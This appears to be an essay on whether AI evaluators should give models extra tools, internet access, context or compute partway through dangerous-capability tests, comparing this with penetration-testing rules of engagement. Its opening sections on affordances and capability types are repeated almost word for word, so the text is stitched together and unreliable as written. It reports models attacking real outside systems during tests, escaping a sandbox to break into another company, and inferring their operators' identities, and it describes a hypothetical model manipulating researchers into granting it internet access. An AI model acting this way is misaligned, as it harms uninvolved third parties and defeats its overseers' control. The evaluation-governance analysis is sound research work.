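# Giving an AI model more tools, network access or context in the middle of an evaluation

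## What is an affordance, and what counts as adding one mid-study?

AI developers, government institutes and independent organisations test whether AI models could cause serious harm. Before a test starts, evaluators normally decide which software tools the model will have, whether it can reach the internet, what they will tell it about the task and how long it may run. Sometimes they change these conditions partway through, because the results so far have left them with a question they cannot answer using the original set-up.

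Suppose an evaluator asks an agent (a model that works through many steps on its own by calling software tools) to break into a practice server and copy a protected file. The practice network has no outside connection. The agent identifies the program on the server and its version number, tries to open the manufacturer's page about that version, gets a network error, tries twice more and stops. The evaluator cannot tell from the log whether the agent lacked the skill to break in or only lacked the page. An hour of internet access would probably show which, but the study plan doesn't include it, and the evaluator has to decide whether to connect the agent anyway.

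This test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an introduction from a Washington think tank, frames the question as what a model can enable a particular actor, or the model itself, to accomplish. Evaluators therefore try to get the model to show the most it can do. They call this elicitation, and it includes prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. Much of the effort goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps.

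The practice network is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems. Safeguards are the filters and refusals that block harmful use of a released model. Evaluators often switch them off for capability tests, since a refusal would hide the ability they are trying to measure. In red teaming, people search for a system's failures by acting as an adversary would, often without a fixed script.

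### Capabilities in principle, now, and within reach

An affordance is, roughly, something in a model's surroundings that lets it act or learn. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, takes its definition from work that Gaver published in 1991. The fullest treatment for AI testing comes from Apollo Research, a London organisation that evaluates models. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, starts from an AI system's effects on the world and traces their causes backwards. The effects come from the system's behaviour, which depends on the affordances available to it and, separately, on its capabilities and its propensities, meaning its tendency to do one thing and not another. Training, computing power, security and the institutions that oversee all of these are further back in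 the chain.

Available affordances, in their definition, are the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has. They then define three sets of capabilities by how each depends on affordances:

- Absolute capabilities are the behaviours that a system could exhibit "given any hypothetical set of available affordances", whether or not it can get to them from its present position.
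- Contextual capabilities are the behaviours it could exhibit "right now given its current set of available affordances".
- Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones and add whatever the system could do with "all the affordances the system could eventually make available" from where it is.

A trained chatbot that is stored but not running has the absolute capability to converse, but it has no contextual or reachable capability to do so until someone loads it.

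Their browser example, from the time of GPT-4, shows a model moving between these sets. The model cannot reliably add two six-digit numbers unaided, but with a browser it can find a calculator site.

| Behaviour | No browser | Browser connected | Calculator page open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing the web | Absolute only | Contextual | Contextual |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | Absolute only | Reachable | Contextual |

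Nobody retrains the model between columns, so its absolute capabilities stay constant, but the number of them it can use changes.

The evaluator in the opening scene has measured whether the model can break into a server without outside help, which is a contextual capability, but wants to know about an absolute one. Sharkey and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can show that a behaviour is among a system's absolute capabilities but cannot conclusively show that it is not. I think this is why the temptation to add another affordance persists.

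## What is an affordance, and what counts as adding one mid-study?

AI developers, government institutes and independent organisations test AI models to find out whether the models could cause serious harm. Evaluators decide which software tools the model can use, whether it can reach the internet, what to tell it about the task and how long it may run. They normally settle this before the test starts, but sometimes they change it partway through because the results have raised a question that the original set-up cannot answer.

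Suppose an evaluator asks an agent (a model that works through many steps on its own by calling software tools) to break into a practice server and copy a protected file. The practice network has no outside connection. The agent identifies the program on the server and its version number, then tries to open the manufacturer's page about that version. It gets a network error, tries twice more and stops. The evaluator cannot tell from the log whether the agent lacked the skill to break in or only needed the page. An hour of internet access would probably answer that question, but the study plan doesn't include it, and the evaluator has to decide whether to connect the agent anyway.

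This test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the question is what a particular actor can accomplish with a model, or what the model can accomplish on its own. Evaluators therefore try to get the model to show the most it can do. They call this elicitation, and it includes prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. Much of the effort goes into the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps.

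The practice network is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems. Safeguards are the filters and refusals that block harmful use of a released model. Evaluators often switch them off for capability tests because a refusal would hide the ability they are trying to measure. In red teaming, people search for a system's failures by acting as an adversary would, often without a fixed script.

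### Capabilities in principle, now, and within reach

An affordance is, roughly, something in a model's surroundings that lets it act or learn. The term predates current AI. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, takes its definition from work that Gaver published in 1991. Apollo Research, a London organisation that evaluates models, gives a fuller treatment for AI testing. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues trace an AI system's effects on the world back to their causes. The effects come from the system's behaviour, which depends on the affordances available to it and, separately, on its capabilities and its propensities, meaning its tendency to do one thing and not another. The causes further back are training, computing power, security and the institutions that oversee all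 of these.

Available affordances, in their definition, are the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has. They then define three sets of capabilities by how each depends on affordances:

- Absolute capabilities are the behaviours that a system could exhibit "given any hypothetical set of available affordances", whether or not it can get to them from its present position.
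- Contextual capabilities are the behaviours it could exhibit "right now given its current set of available affordances".
- Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones and add whatever the system could do with "all the affordances the system could eventually make available" from where it is.

A trained chatbot that is in storage and not running has the absolute capability to converse, but it has no contextual or reachable capability to do so until someone loads it.

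Their browser example, from the time of GPT-4, shows how behaviours move between these sets. A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers unaided can use a browser to find a calculator site.

| Behaviour | No browser | Browser connected | Calculator page open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing the web | Absolute only | Contextual | Contextual |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | Absolute only | Reachable | Contextual |

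Nobody retrains the model between columns, so its absolute capabilities stay constant and only the number it can use changes.

The evaluator in the opening scene has measured a contextual capability, breaking into a server without outside help, but wants to know about an absolute one. Sharkey and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can show that a system has an absolute capability but cannot conclusively show that it lacks one. The evaluator may therefore be tempted to keep adding things even if the agent fails with a browser too, because some further tool might still have made the difference.

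The table also shows why it is hard to tell how much a grant, meaning a decision by evaluators to give the model an affordance, actually gives the model. An evaluator who approves a browser also approves whatever the model can find with it, which includes harmless things like a calculator but also file-sharing services and public code repositories. Even a single tool can do more than its name suggests. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* describes one connector to GitHub, the code-hosting site, that lets an agent both submit code and read other people's proposed changes.

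The people running a test are also part of the model's surroundings. Sharkey and colleagues describe a system whose only outlet is a terminal for talking to researchers, but which is capable enough to manipulate them into giving it internet access. By their definitions, browsing was among that system's reachable capabilities before anyone connected it to the internet. They had future systems in mind, but the same reasoning applies without manipulation. If an agent truthfully reports that it needs a web page, and its evaluators tend to supply what agents ask for, then web access was already among its reachable capabilities.

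*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a later work from Apollo, distinguishes affordances from permissions, which govern how a system may use its affordances. A model might have the technical access to read posts on a social media site but no permission to publish any. An evaluator who wants to know whether a missing page explains a failure could keep the grant small by allowing the model to read and forbidding everything else, provided that the software enforces the rule instead of only stating it in the prompt.

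### What evaluators can add

Evaluators have a good deal more than browsers to hand out:

- Tools let a model do something with its output besides display it. A code interpreter runs the program that the model has written, so the model can see the error message and try again.
- A network connection leads to other systems, and through them to further affordances. It can be as narrow as one approved site or as wide as the whole internet.
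- Credentials, such as passwords, keys and accounts, turn a system that the model can merely contact into one that it can use. They can also multiply. Stix and colleagues note that a model able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or escalate its own privileges.
- Context is information: a manual, a hint, a description of the target, a statement of who has authorised what.
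- Time and compute buy longer runs, more attempts and more text that the model can take in at once. They add no new kind of action, but a method that works one time in fifty starts to matter when the model can try it two hundred times.
- Removing a safeguard frees behaviour that the model was already capable of. Sharkey and colleagues count guardrails among the things that determine affordances, and their examples include a rule that a system must ask a human before it goes online, spends money or runs code.

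How much any of these adds depends on the model. Grey and Segerie (2025) mention in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, that GPT-4's ability to play Minecraft became apparent only once researchers gave it a suitable scaffold and tools. Sharkey and colleagues thought the systems of their day were too unreliable to make full use of scaffolding, and expected slightly more capable ones to gain far more from it. The same addition can therefore make little difference to one model and a large difference to its successor, which is a reason not to reuse a judgment about access from an older study.

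Unlike tools or network access, context doesn't give a model new ways to act. A model that has read a manual can send the same commands as before. On a strict reading of the Apollo framework, context is not an affordance. Sharkey and colleagues treat prompts and attached documents as parts of the AI system itself, so adding a manual for hacking software produces a system with different absolute capabilities. Grey and Segerie instead include context among the resources that evaluators give a model during testing.

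The wider usage is better for thinking about evaluators' decisions. The evaluator in the opening scene could connect the agent to the internet or paste the manufacturer's page into its prompt. Either would answer the same question and change the conditions of the study. If pasting the page didn't count as adding an affordance, a large change could be treated as no change.

Context also affects what a model does with channels it already has. Anthropic (2026) re-ran parts of test sessions in which its Claude models had attacked real outside systems, changing the information the models saw but not their access. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with it significantly less often. Claude Mythos 5 changed its actions little when given stronger signs that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.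 The effect of added information varied, so an evaluator cannot assume that telling a model more will make it either bolder or more careful.

### Five ways a model comes to have more access

A model on the open internet during a test may have got there in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

Some access is a planned experimental condition. Grey and Segerie describe testing the same ability under minimal, typical and maximal affordances. In a coding test, the model might have no documentation and no way to run code in the minimal condition, basic code execution in the typical one, and documentation, debugging tools and full execution environments in the maximal one. They suggest starting with the minimal condition and adding affordances gradually. The model then gains access after the study has begun, but the designers chose each step in advance and can compare results between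 steps.

A permissive default is access that every model gets because the standard set-up includes it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, routinely enabled internet access in its cyber tests so that agents could download tools. After agents targeted real people and organisations, AISI acknowledged in its *Incident Report* (2026) that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough. AISI has since decided that evaluators must actively justify internet access rather than enable it by default.

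A configuration error can add an affordance without anyone deciding to add it. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, the prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. This kind of error gives the model both a network connection and false context about it.

A model can also gain access on its own. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had exploited an unknown software flaw to leave their isolated environment, then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A model can also gain context without escaping. AISI (2026) ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox with countermeasures in place, and the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

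The remaining route is the mid-study grant, also called affordance escalation, in which, after the study has begun, evaluators give the model something that the study plan did not specify. Connecting the agent in the opening scene would be an example. It would count whether the evaluator connected a paused agent and let it carry on or restarted the task with a browser in place, although the two would produce different evidence. Restoring a connection that the plan specified but a fault cut is a repair and does not count. A plan that lets staff add tools "as needed" is a harder case, but a tool added under it still counts because the plan does not specify what will be added or when.

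One study can contain several of these, so it is safer to classify each affordance than each study. An evaluator might approve access to a single documentation site, while a badly written network rule opens the rest of the internet. Access to the site is a mid-study grant, and access to everything else is a configuration error. If the agent then finds a password online and uses it, that credential is an affordance the agent obtained itself.

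The AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI cases are the best-known examples of models reaching live systems during tests, but none of them began with evaluators granting access mid-study. They are good evidence of what models may do with access, but not of how often evaluators add it partway through or how well they judge it when they do.

A mid-study grant is "curiosity-driven" when its purpose is to learn more. The term doesn't imply carelessness, since wanting to know why an agent failed is most of an evaluator's job. Extending a run to make up for an hour lost to a server crash doesn't count, nor does loosening a filter because it keeps breaking the test software. Anyone with the study plan and the access logs can check whether a grant was planned, but not why it was made, unless the evaluator recorded the reason at the time.

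## Why do evaluators give a model more partway through?

Evaluators seldom publish their reasons for changing a test partway through. Most of what outsiders know comes from testing guidelines, experiments on how much the set-up affects scores, and a few evaluators' remarks about their own decisions. The simplest reason is that the model may have failed because of how the test was set up, not because it lacked the ability.

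### Failures caused by the set-up

METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote guidelines for this problem in March 2024. They assume that the evaluator has one set of tasks for improving the scaffold and prompts and another that produces the final score. When the model fails a task, the evaluator puts the failure into one of three groups:

- Spurious failures have little to do with the model's underlying ability, and a small fix would remove them from almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, or a refusal.
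- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for the task at hand that might cause trouble on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), but a model that checks less will make more mistakes elsewhere.

Evaluators may correct spurious failures even during the final test. They can fix the fault and rerun the task, work around it and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. They can work on real failures using the practice tasks, but they have to count any that remain in the final test as failures. They may treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures.

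The failure of the agent that could not open the manufacturer's page is hard to classify. METR counts a missing resource as a bug, along with a sandbox that is accidentally stricter than intended and information that human testers relied on but the agent cannot get. The closed network is therefore a bug if the designers calibrated the task on human experts who had the page open. But if they built the task so that a skilled attacker could solve it from what is on the practice network, the agent lacks a fact specific to one task, which METR classes as a real failure. The transcript looks the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to find out how the designers built and tested the task.

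The failure might also be spurious in a different way. METR's list of spurious failures includes trying to use tools that aren't available, and METR suggests that a line in every prompt can supply missing general information about how the tools work. If nobody told the agent that the network was closed, the evaluator should tell it and see whether it then looks for the weakness in the program itself.

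METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". One of its rules also forbids researchers from using their discretion over which runs to repeat or exclude in a way that lowers the total score, so these choices can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. This protects against a developer who wants a model to look safe, but not against an evaluator who is too generous with fixes.

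Evaluators usually find these failures by reading transcripts, the logs of what an agent wrote and did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) examined 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 cybersecurity tasks. One model refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, mostly by typing its refusal into the tool for submitting answers. The success rate alone would have made this look like a lack of skill. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* describes a tool that automates some of this reading and can identify things missing from an agent's environment. Transcripts can also show that an agent had too much access. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, describes using them to find and correct cases of cheating.

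A model's explanation of its own failure is weak evidence. One model in the AISI study ended an attempt with a flowery farewell that blamed "our lack of access to the critical program files". The researchers treated messages like this as signs that a model was giving up. On ten tasks that no model solved, three other models said in 20–60% of their messages that the task was impossible with the information provided, asked for more, or told the user what to do. An evaluator who took all these messages at face value would have made many grants. The newest models hardly ever did this, though that doesn't make their explanations reliable.

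Running a second model is a better check, and it doesn't require giving the model under test anything new. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a 2026 conference paper, tested two models in several coding scaffolds and found that each scaffold had its own typical failures, which recurred with both models. If a model that has solved similar tasks elsewhere stalls at the same point as the model under test, the set-up is more likely to be the cause.

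### How much more a model can do with more

Evaluators also worry that a developer might release a model because it scored low on hacking tasks, when it would have done well with better tools or a longer run.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe an old example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw in a benchmark's original set-up. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Models have changed a great deal since then, but recent work on computing budgets also suggests that models can do more when given more, at least on cyber tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimated the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that the best models could complete 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens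 per task increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

A larger token budget could easily change a decision. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which might take it past a risk threshold. In AISI's tests, about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, so the extra budget is cheap for a single task.

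Extra tokens have very different effects on other kinds of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The table gives the average gain over the usual budget or, where that budget is a range, over the top of the range.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
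|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the models varied widely. The gains in software were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. When AISI measured from 1 million tokens instead, it found a rise of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks. Large usual budgets don't explain the HealthBench result, since the models did hardly any better with about 600 times the usual budget.

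Feedback seems to account for some of the difference. McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. An agent attacking a server gets much of this feedback from the task itself, since the break-in either works or doesn't. So an evaluator considering a longer run should ask whether the agent will be able to tell when it is wrong.

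The evidence on scaffolds and tools is more mixed. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds across five models on 139 general-assistant questions, with three attempts at each. The largest gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect; if they count as failures, the gap is 14 points. Starace also reports that one scaffold kept a different set of tools from the other two, contrary to the preregistered plan, so the tools may explain part of the gap. With the affected runs excluded, Opus depended on the scaffold more than either of Anthropic's smaller models did on the harder questions, although Starace had expected the most capable models to depend on it least.

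METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found a much smaller effect. METR normally runs models in its own fairly general scaffolds, and sceptics had suggested that models would do better in commercial coding tools. When METR resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also found that the choice of scaffold changed success rates by at most 8 percentage points, although the number of tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40.

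An addition can lower a model's score. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites an experiment in which Lin and colleagues measured each component of an improved scaffold separately. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points and tools added 3.3, but the new system prompt lowered the score by 2.3.

Evaluators therefore have good reason to worry about low scores, especially for cyber tasks on small budgets, but they can't assume that a particular addition will matter. None of these studies compared the same agent with and without internet access. The evaluator in the opening scene can plausibly guess that the manufacturer's page would help, but has no measurement from elsewhere to support that guess.

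A low score also doesn't have to mislead anyone if the evaluator reports it properly. AISI recommends publishing a curve that shows how performance rises with the budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stopped, the score is only a lower bound. Similarly, the evaluator can state which tools were missing, such as access to public documentation. Release decisions may then have to be more cautious than the score alone would suggest, but that is better than treating an unfinished test as reassuring.

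### What a real attacker would have

Another argument for giving a model more tools or access partway through is that a real attacker would have them too. Hackers have browsers, so evaluators learn little about what hackers could do with an agent if they test it without one.

Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote their paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further and argue that evaluators may need advantages that hackers lack. Suppose evaluators fail to hack anything with a model and conclude that it adds nothing to the danger from hackers. That conclusion holds only if the evaluators are better than the hackers at getting results out of the model. If they lack something the hackers have, their failure proves very little. The advantages they need might include a version of the model without safety training or the ability to train it further for the dangerous task. Evaluators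 would lose these advantages if someone stole the model, since a thief could do the same things.

This is a good argument for testing hard, but it doesn't establish when to stop, because a failed test never rules an ability out. Evaluators who have added a browser could go on to add a better debugger and then a human expert to consult, since a determined attacker might have both. They can only settle where to stop by deciding what kind of attacker the evaluation is about. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, specialist knowledge and computing resources. An evaluation about amateurs should give the model roughly what amateurs would give it. Adding an expert's notes halfway through would make amateurs look more dangerous than they are.

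The argument also supports live internet access much less than it first appears to. Barnett and Thiergart's examples of extra advantages change the model or the way evaluators use it, and neither kind of change requires connecting the model to anyone else's computer. An agent on the open internet can reach companies and individuals who don't know about the test, haven't agreed to it and may never see the results. An attacker wouldn't ask their permission either. Evaluators can learn which abilities matter from what an attacker is prepared to do, but that doesn't give them the right to do the same.

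These people could also be at risk if the test misses a dangerous ability, because the developer may then release the model and expose far more people to it. That risk is why dangerous-capability evaluations are worth doing, but it justifies using live systems only if there is no safer way to find out what the model can do. For the gravest risks, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) proposes using substitute tasks and checking carefully that they are good substitutes, because directly exploring whether a model could cause large-scale harm would be dangerous.

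### When time is short

Outside evaluators often have very little time with a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that those testing Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release had about a week. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt existing ones, build their own scaffolds or re-run failed tests.

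Many evaluators also have little access to the model. They can send it prompts and read its answers, but can't inspect its internal workings or train it further. They may not know which tools or instructions the released version will have, which makes failures harder to interpret. If a model declines a dangerous question, it might lack the knowledge, or its developer might have told it not to answer.

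If the opening scene took place on the second-to-last day of such a week, the evaluator would have no time to build a better scaffold and no permission to train the model, but would control the sandbox and could open its network in a few minutes. With so little time left, the quickest change would look like the best one. This is an inference from the conditions Charnock and colleagues describe, and they don't report that anyone has done it.

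A deadline is also a reason to leave the set-up alone. New tools need debugging, and if the agent behaves strangely with a browser, evaluators have two problems to explain and no time to investigate either. They may not be able to repeat the original condition for a fair comparison. If the agent succeeds on the last afternoon, they go into the release decision with a single success under unplanned conditions.

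More time would relieve the pressure, but developers would have to support a longer evaluation, and the model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluators end up testing a different version from the one released. Giving evaluators better information might be easier. Charnock and colleagues put the system prompt and the released model's tools and permissions in their most basic level of disclosure. Evaluators who receive these before the first day can include the relevant tools in their original plan.

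### Surprise and interest

Evaluators probably sometimes add access because they have seen something odd and want to understand it. This motive is the hardest to document. No study seems to have asked AI evaluators why they add access partway through, or examined how they escalate after a null or surprising result, so the evidence is limited to a few first-person remarks in published work.

The clearest example comes from METR's comparison of scaffolds. The researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and plotted how its performance rose as it used them. The researcher was "somewhat worried about the relative lack of a plateau" in the Claude Code curve, so ran another measurement with 32 million tokens. The preliminary result barely changed, but METR still published it, along with the reason for the increase. Adding tokens partway through the study was about as safe as such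 a change can be, because it let the agent work for longer on the same tasks without giving it access to any new systems.

The AISI researchers who read the 6,390 transcripts are even more open about their curiosity. "For fun, we checked a hunch", they write, that one model tended to use emotional and idiomatic language, and they found it in about 30% of that model's messages. They were also curious whether the reasoning models were using their reasoning mode. Two of them hardly used it, although the researchers had set it to high. That could have affected what the scores meant, so the check turned out to be useful. The researchers answered both questions from logs they already had.

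Evaluators can also decide beforehand what kind of further testing a surprising result will lead to, without knowing what the surprise will be. In 2024, AISI described three tiers of testing, in which "concerning or surprising findings" from quick automated tests lead to more intensive tests. The second tier adds manual work and some expert red teaming over one to two weeks. The third can include studies of how much the model helps people and may take several weeks. AISI called the tiers a work in progress.

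There is a case for leaving evaluators some room to improvise. METR (2024) noted in an early evaluation protocol that evaluators who work interactively with a particular model can adapt to its strengths and weaknesses, and that writing general tests in advance and specifying how to interpret them is harder. METR also expected time spent with a new generation of models to reveal risks nobody had anticipated. Evaluators who never follow up odd results will miss some of these risks.

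METR's and AISI's accounts, in which curiosity leads to nothing riskier than a longer run or another look at the logs, may not be typical. Researchers are more likely to write about decisions that turned out well, and some can't publish freely. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement and says that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. Nothing suggests that OpenAI removed anything about METR's motives, but readers can't expect a report produced on those terms to fully record how the evaluators made their decisions.

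An evaluator can also have several motives at once. One who mainly wants to see what the agent would do with a browser can truthfully add that attackers have browsers and that the current score may be too low. The main motive is easier to judge from what else the evaluator has done. Someone worried about a faulty set-up will have checked the task design or tried another model, and someone relying on the attacker argument will be able to say which attacker they mean.

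### Which reasons justify acting at once

Evaluators can make a repair immediately, because it gives the model only what the study's designers intended it to have. They can also immediately tell the agent something true about the existing set-up, such as that the network is closed. This is technically a mid-study grant if the plan didn't include it, but it opens no new route to other systems. Evaluators should record the statement and give it to every run that will count towards the same score.

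Evaluators can often justify giving the agent more time or compute right away, too. There is good evidence that small budgets hide cyber ability, and the agent stays in the same environment. The exception is when nobody has checked the sandbox for longer runs, because a larger budget also gives the agent more chances to find a way out. Evaluators can keep the original result and report the longer run beside it, as METR did.

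Attackers' access to browsers can justify a new study, but it rarely justifies giving the agent a browser partway through an evaluation. Attackers had browsers before the evaluation began, and the agent's failed attempt doesn't change that. If the test should include browsers, the original plan was wrong, and the evaluators should revise it, specifying which attacker they have in mind and considering who the agent could reach online. Similarly, if a score may be too low because the agent lacked tools, the evaluators can report that limitation and test the tools as a separate condition. Adding them to a study already under way would make the results harder to compare.

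Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its voluntary code of practice for AI developers, changed access can be a reason to evaluate a model again. Companies carry out lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life, and they can define those points by changes in affordances or inference compute (the computing a model uses while it works). The chapter wasn't written for evaluators whose agent has stalled, but the same approach would work if they started a new evaluation whenever they gave the agent new access.

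A deadline alone doesn't justify giving the model more tools, network access or context. It may justify asking the developer for more time, or agreeing before the next evaluation which additions staff can make without further approval. Interest in an odd result is enough reason to read more transcripts, correct the scoring or run the same task again. If those steps don't answer the question and only wider access would, the evaluator has a good reason to propose a new study.

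In the case of the agent and the manufacturer's page, the evaluator can check how the designers tried out the task, tell the agent that it has no internet connection, and run another model on the same server, all in the same afternoon. If the designers' notes show that the human testers had the page, giving the agent a copy repairs the task. If the testers didn't have it, the agent has failed the task as designed, and whether it would succeed with a browser is a separate question that needs its own plan.

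## How do red teams handle a change of scope during a test?

Red teamers follow leads. Someone who finds a password in a forgotten file will try it on the next server, and what they find there will decide what they try after that. A benchmark instead gives every model the same tasks, tools and scoring rules so that evaluators can compare the results, and what a model does on one task doesn't affect the next. Red teamers can't write down all their steps beforehand, and sooner or later a lead may point outside the scope of the test, meaning the targets, networks and actions they have permission for.

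Security professionals had to deal with changes of scope long before AI models could hack. In penetration testing, an organisation asks testers to attack its systems as a real intruder would and report what they managed to do.

### Rules of engagement

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US standards agency (Scarfone, Souppaya et al., 2008), divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers go back and forth between discovery and attack. A successful break-in may show them more of the network or give them higher privileges. They can also install more tools on the compromised machine and use them to reach the next one. If they can't exploit one weakness, they try another.

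A tester's access therefore grows throughout the test, and most of that growth needs no new permission because the client agreed to it in advance. The agreement is a document called the rules of engagement, which the leader of the test team and the client's senior management sign before any testing begins. In NIST's template it covers:

- the systems that testers may attack, identified by network address, and an "exclude list" of systems they must leave alone, such as a payroll database that the client can't afford to lose
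- what testers may do to those systems, which tools they may use, and whether they may create or change files
- whom to call if something goes wrong
- the criteria for halting the test, and how to restart it afterwards

If another company hosts part of the client's network, that company usually has to consent in writing too. NIST also tells testers to verify that every public address on their list belongs to the client, since a mistake could lead them to attack someone else's system.

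Once the test starts, testers have to keep to the rules unless the person who signed them, or whoever is in command, gives specific permission to deviate, normally in writing. If testers aren't sure whether something is in scope, they meet the client's contact to discuss it. They also log the time, tool, commands and machine address for each test they run, so the client can tell their activity from a real intruder's. If there is an incident, NIST recommends that they stop testing until the client has dealt with it and approved a restart, although in many cases they need to stop only on the affected systems.

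This guidance shows what careful testers are supposed to do, not how often they do it. Testers who follow a lead from one authorised server to another are doing the ordinary work of the test, but going on to a server that isn't on the list is a change of scope, even though it may feel like the natural next step. The two are easy to confuse in AI red teaming.

### When the tester gets stuck

The agent that couldn't open the manufacturer's page had run out of leads, unlike a tester who has too many. Human testers also get stuck, and European financial regulators have written rules for helping them.

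*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) governs red-team attacks on the live systems of banks, stock exchanges and other important financial firms. A small control team inside the firm manages the test, and test managers from a public authority oversee it. The staff who defend the network don't know the test is happening. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers report progress at least weekly.

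If the testers can't get further on their own, the control team can give them a "leg-up", which may be information or access, such as a connection to an internal network they have failed to break into. The European Commission allows leg-ups only where there is no reasonable alternative, but it accepts a shortage of time as a reason. That makes sense for a bank, because criminals can spend longer than 12 weeks on the outer defences. If the testers never get past those, the bank learns nothing about the inner ones.

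Before the attack starts, the testers must plan which leg-ups to prepare and when to use them, and both the control team and the authority must approve the plan. The control team can then provide a planned leg-up promptly, but it needs the test managers' agreement to add a new one or change an existing one. The head of the control team and the test managers must both approve any change to the timeline, scope or target systems. The head of the control team can suspend the test if it threatens data or critical services, including those of other firms.

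Under rules like these, the evaluators in the opening scene would have asked before the test what the agent might get stuck on. Missing documentation is an obvious answer, so they could have prepared a copy of the page and specified in the test plan that they would hand it over after, say, three failed attempts to fetch it. They could still have opened the network during the test, but only if someone other than the evaluator watching the agent fail had agreed.

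Leg-ups also limit what a test can establish. Testers who had to be given a connection to the internal network may show that an intruder could do great damage from there, but not that an intruder could get there. Similarly, if an agent breaks in after an evaluator supplies the missing page, the test hasn't shown that the agent could break in without it.

### Why a model isn't like a hired tester

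Penetration testing relies heavily on the client having good reason to trust the testers. The European Commission requires external testers to provide certifications and at least five references, carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence, and include a manager with at least five years' experience on their team. Testers who ignore the rules risk their careers and possibly prosecution. An evaluator can put the same rules in a model's prompt, but the model has no career to lose and nobody can sue it. Anthropic's re-runs of its own incidents also showed that giving a model more information may not change what it does.

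A deeper problem is that the two kinds of test examine different things. A bank uses testers it already trusts to learn about its network, while AI evaluators use a practice network they built to learn about the model. The evaluators can't ask for references for a new model, because nobody yet knows how it behaves when it reaches the edge of its scope.

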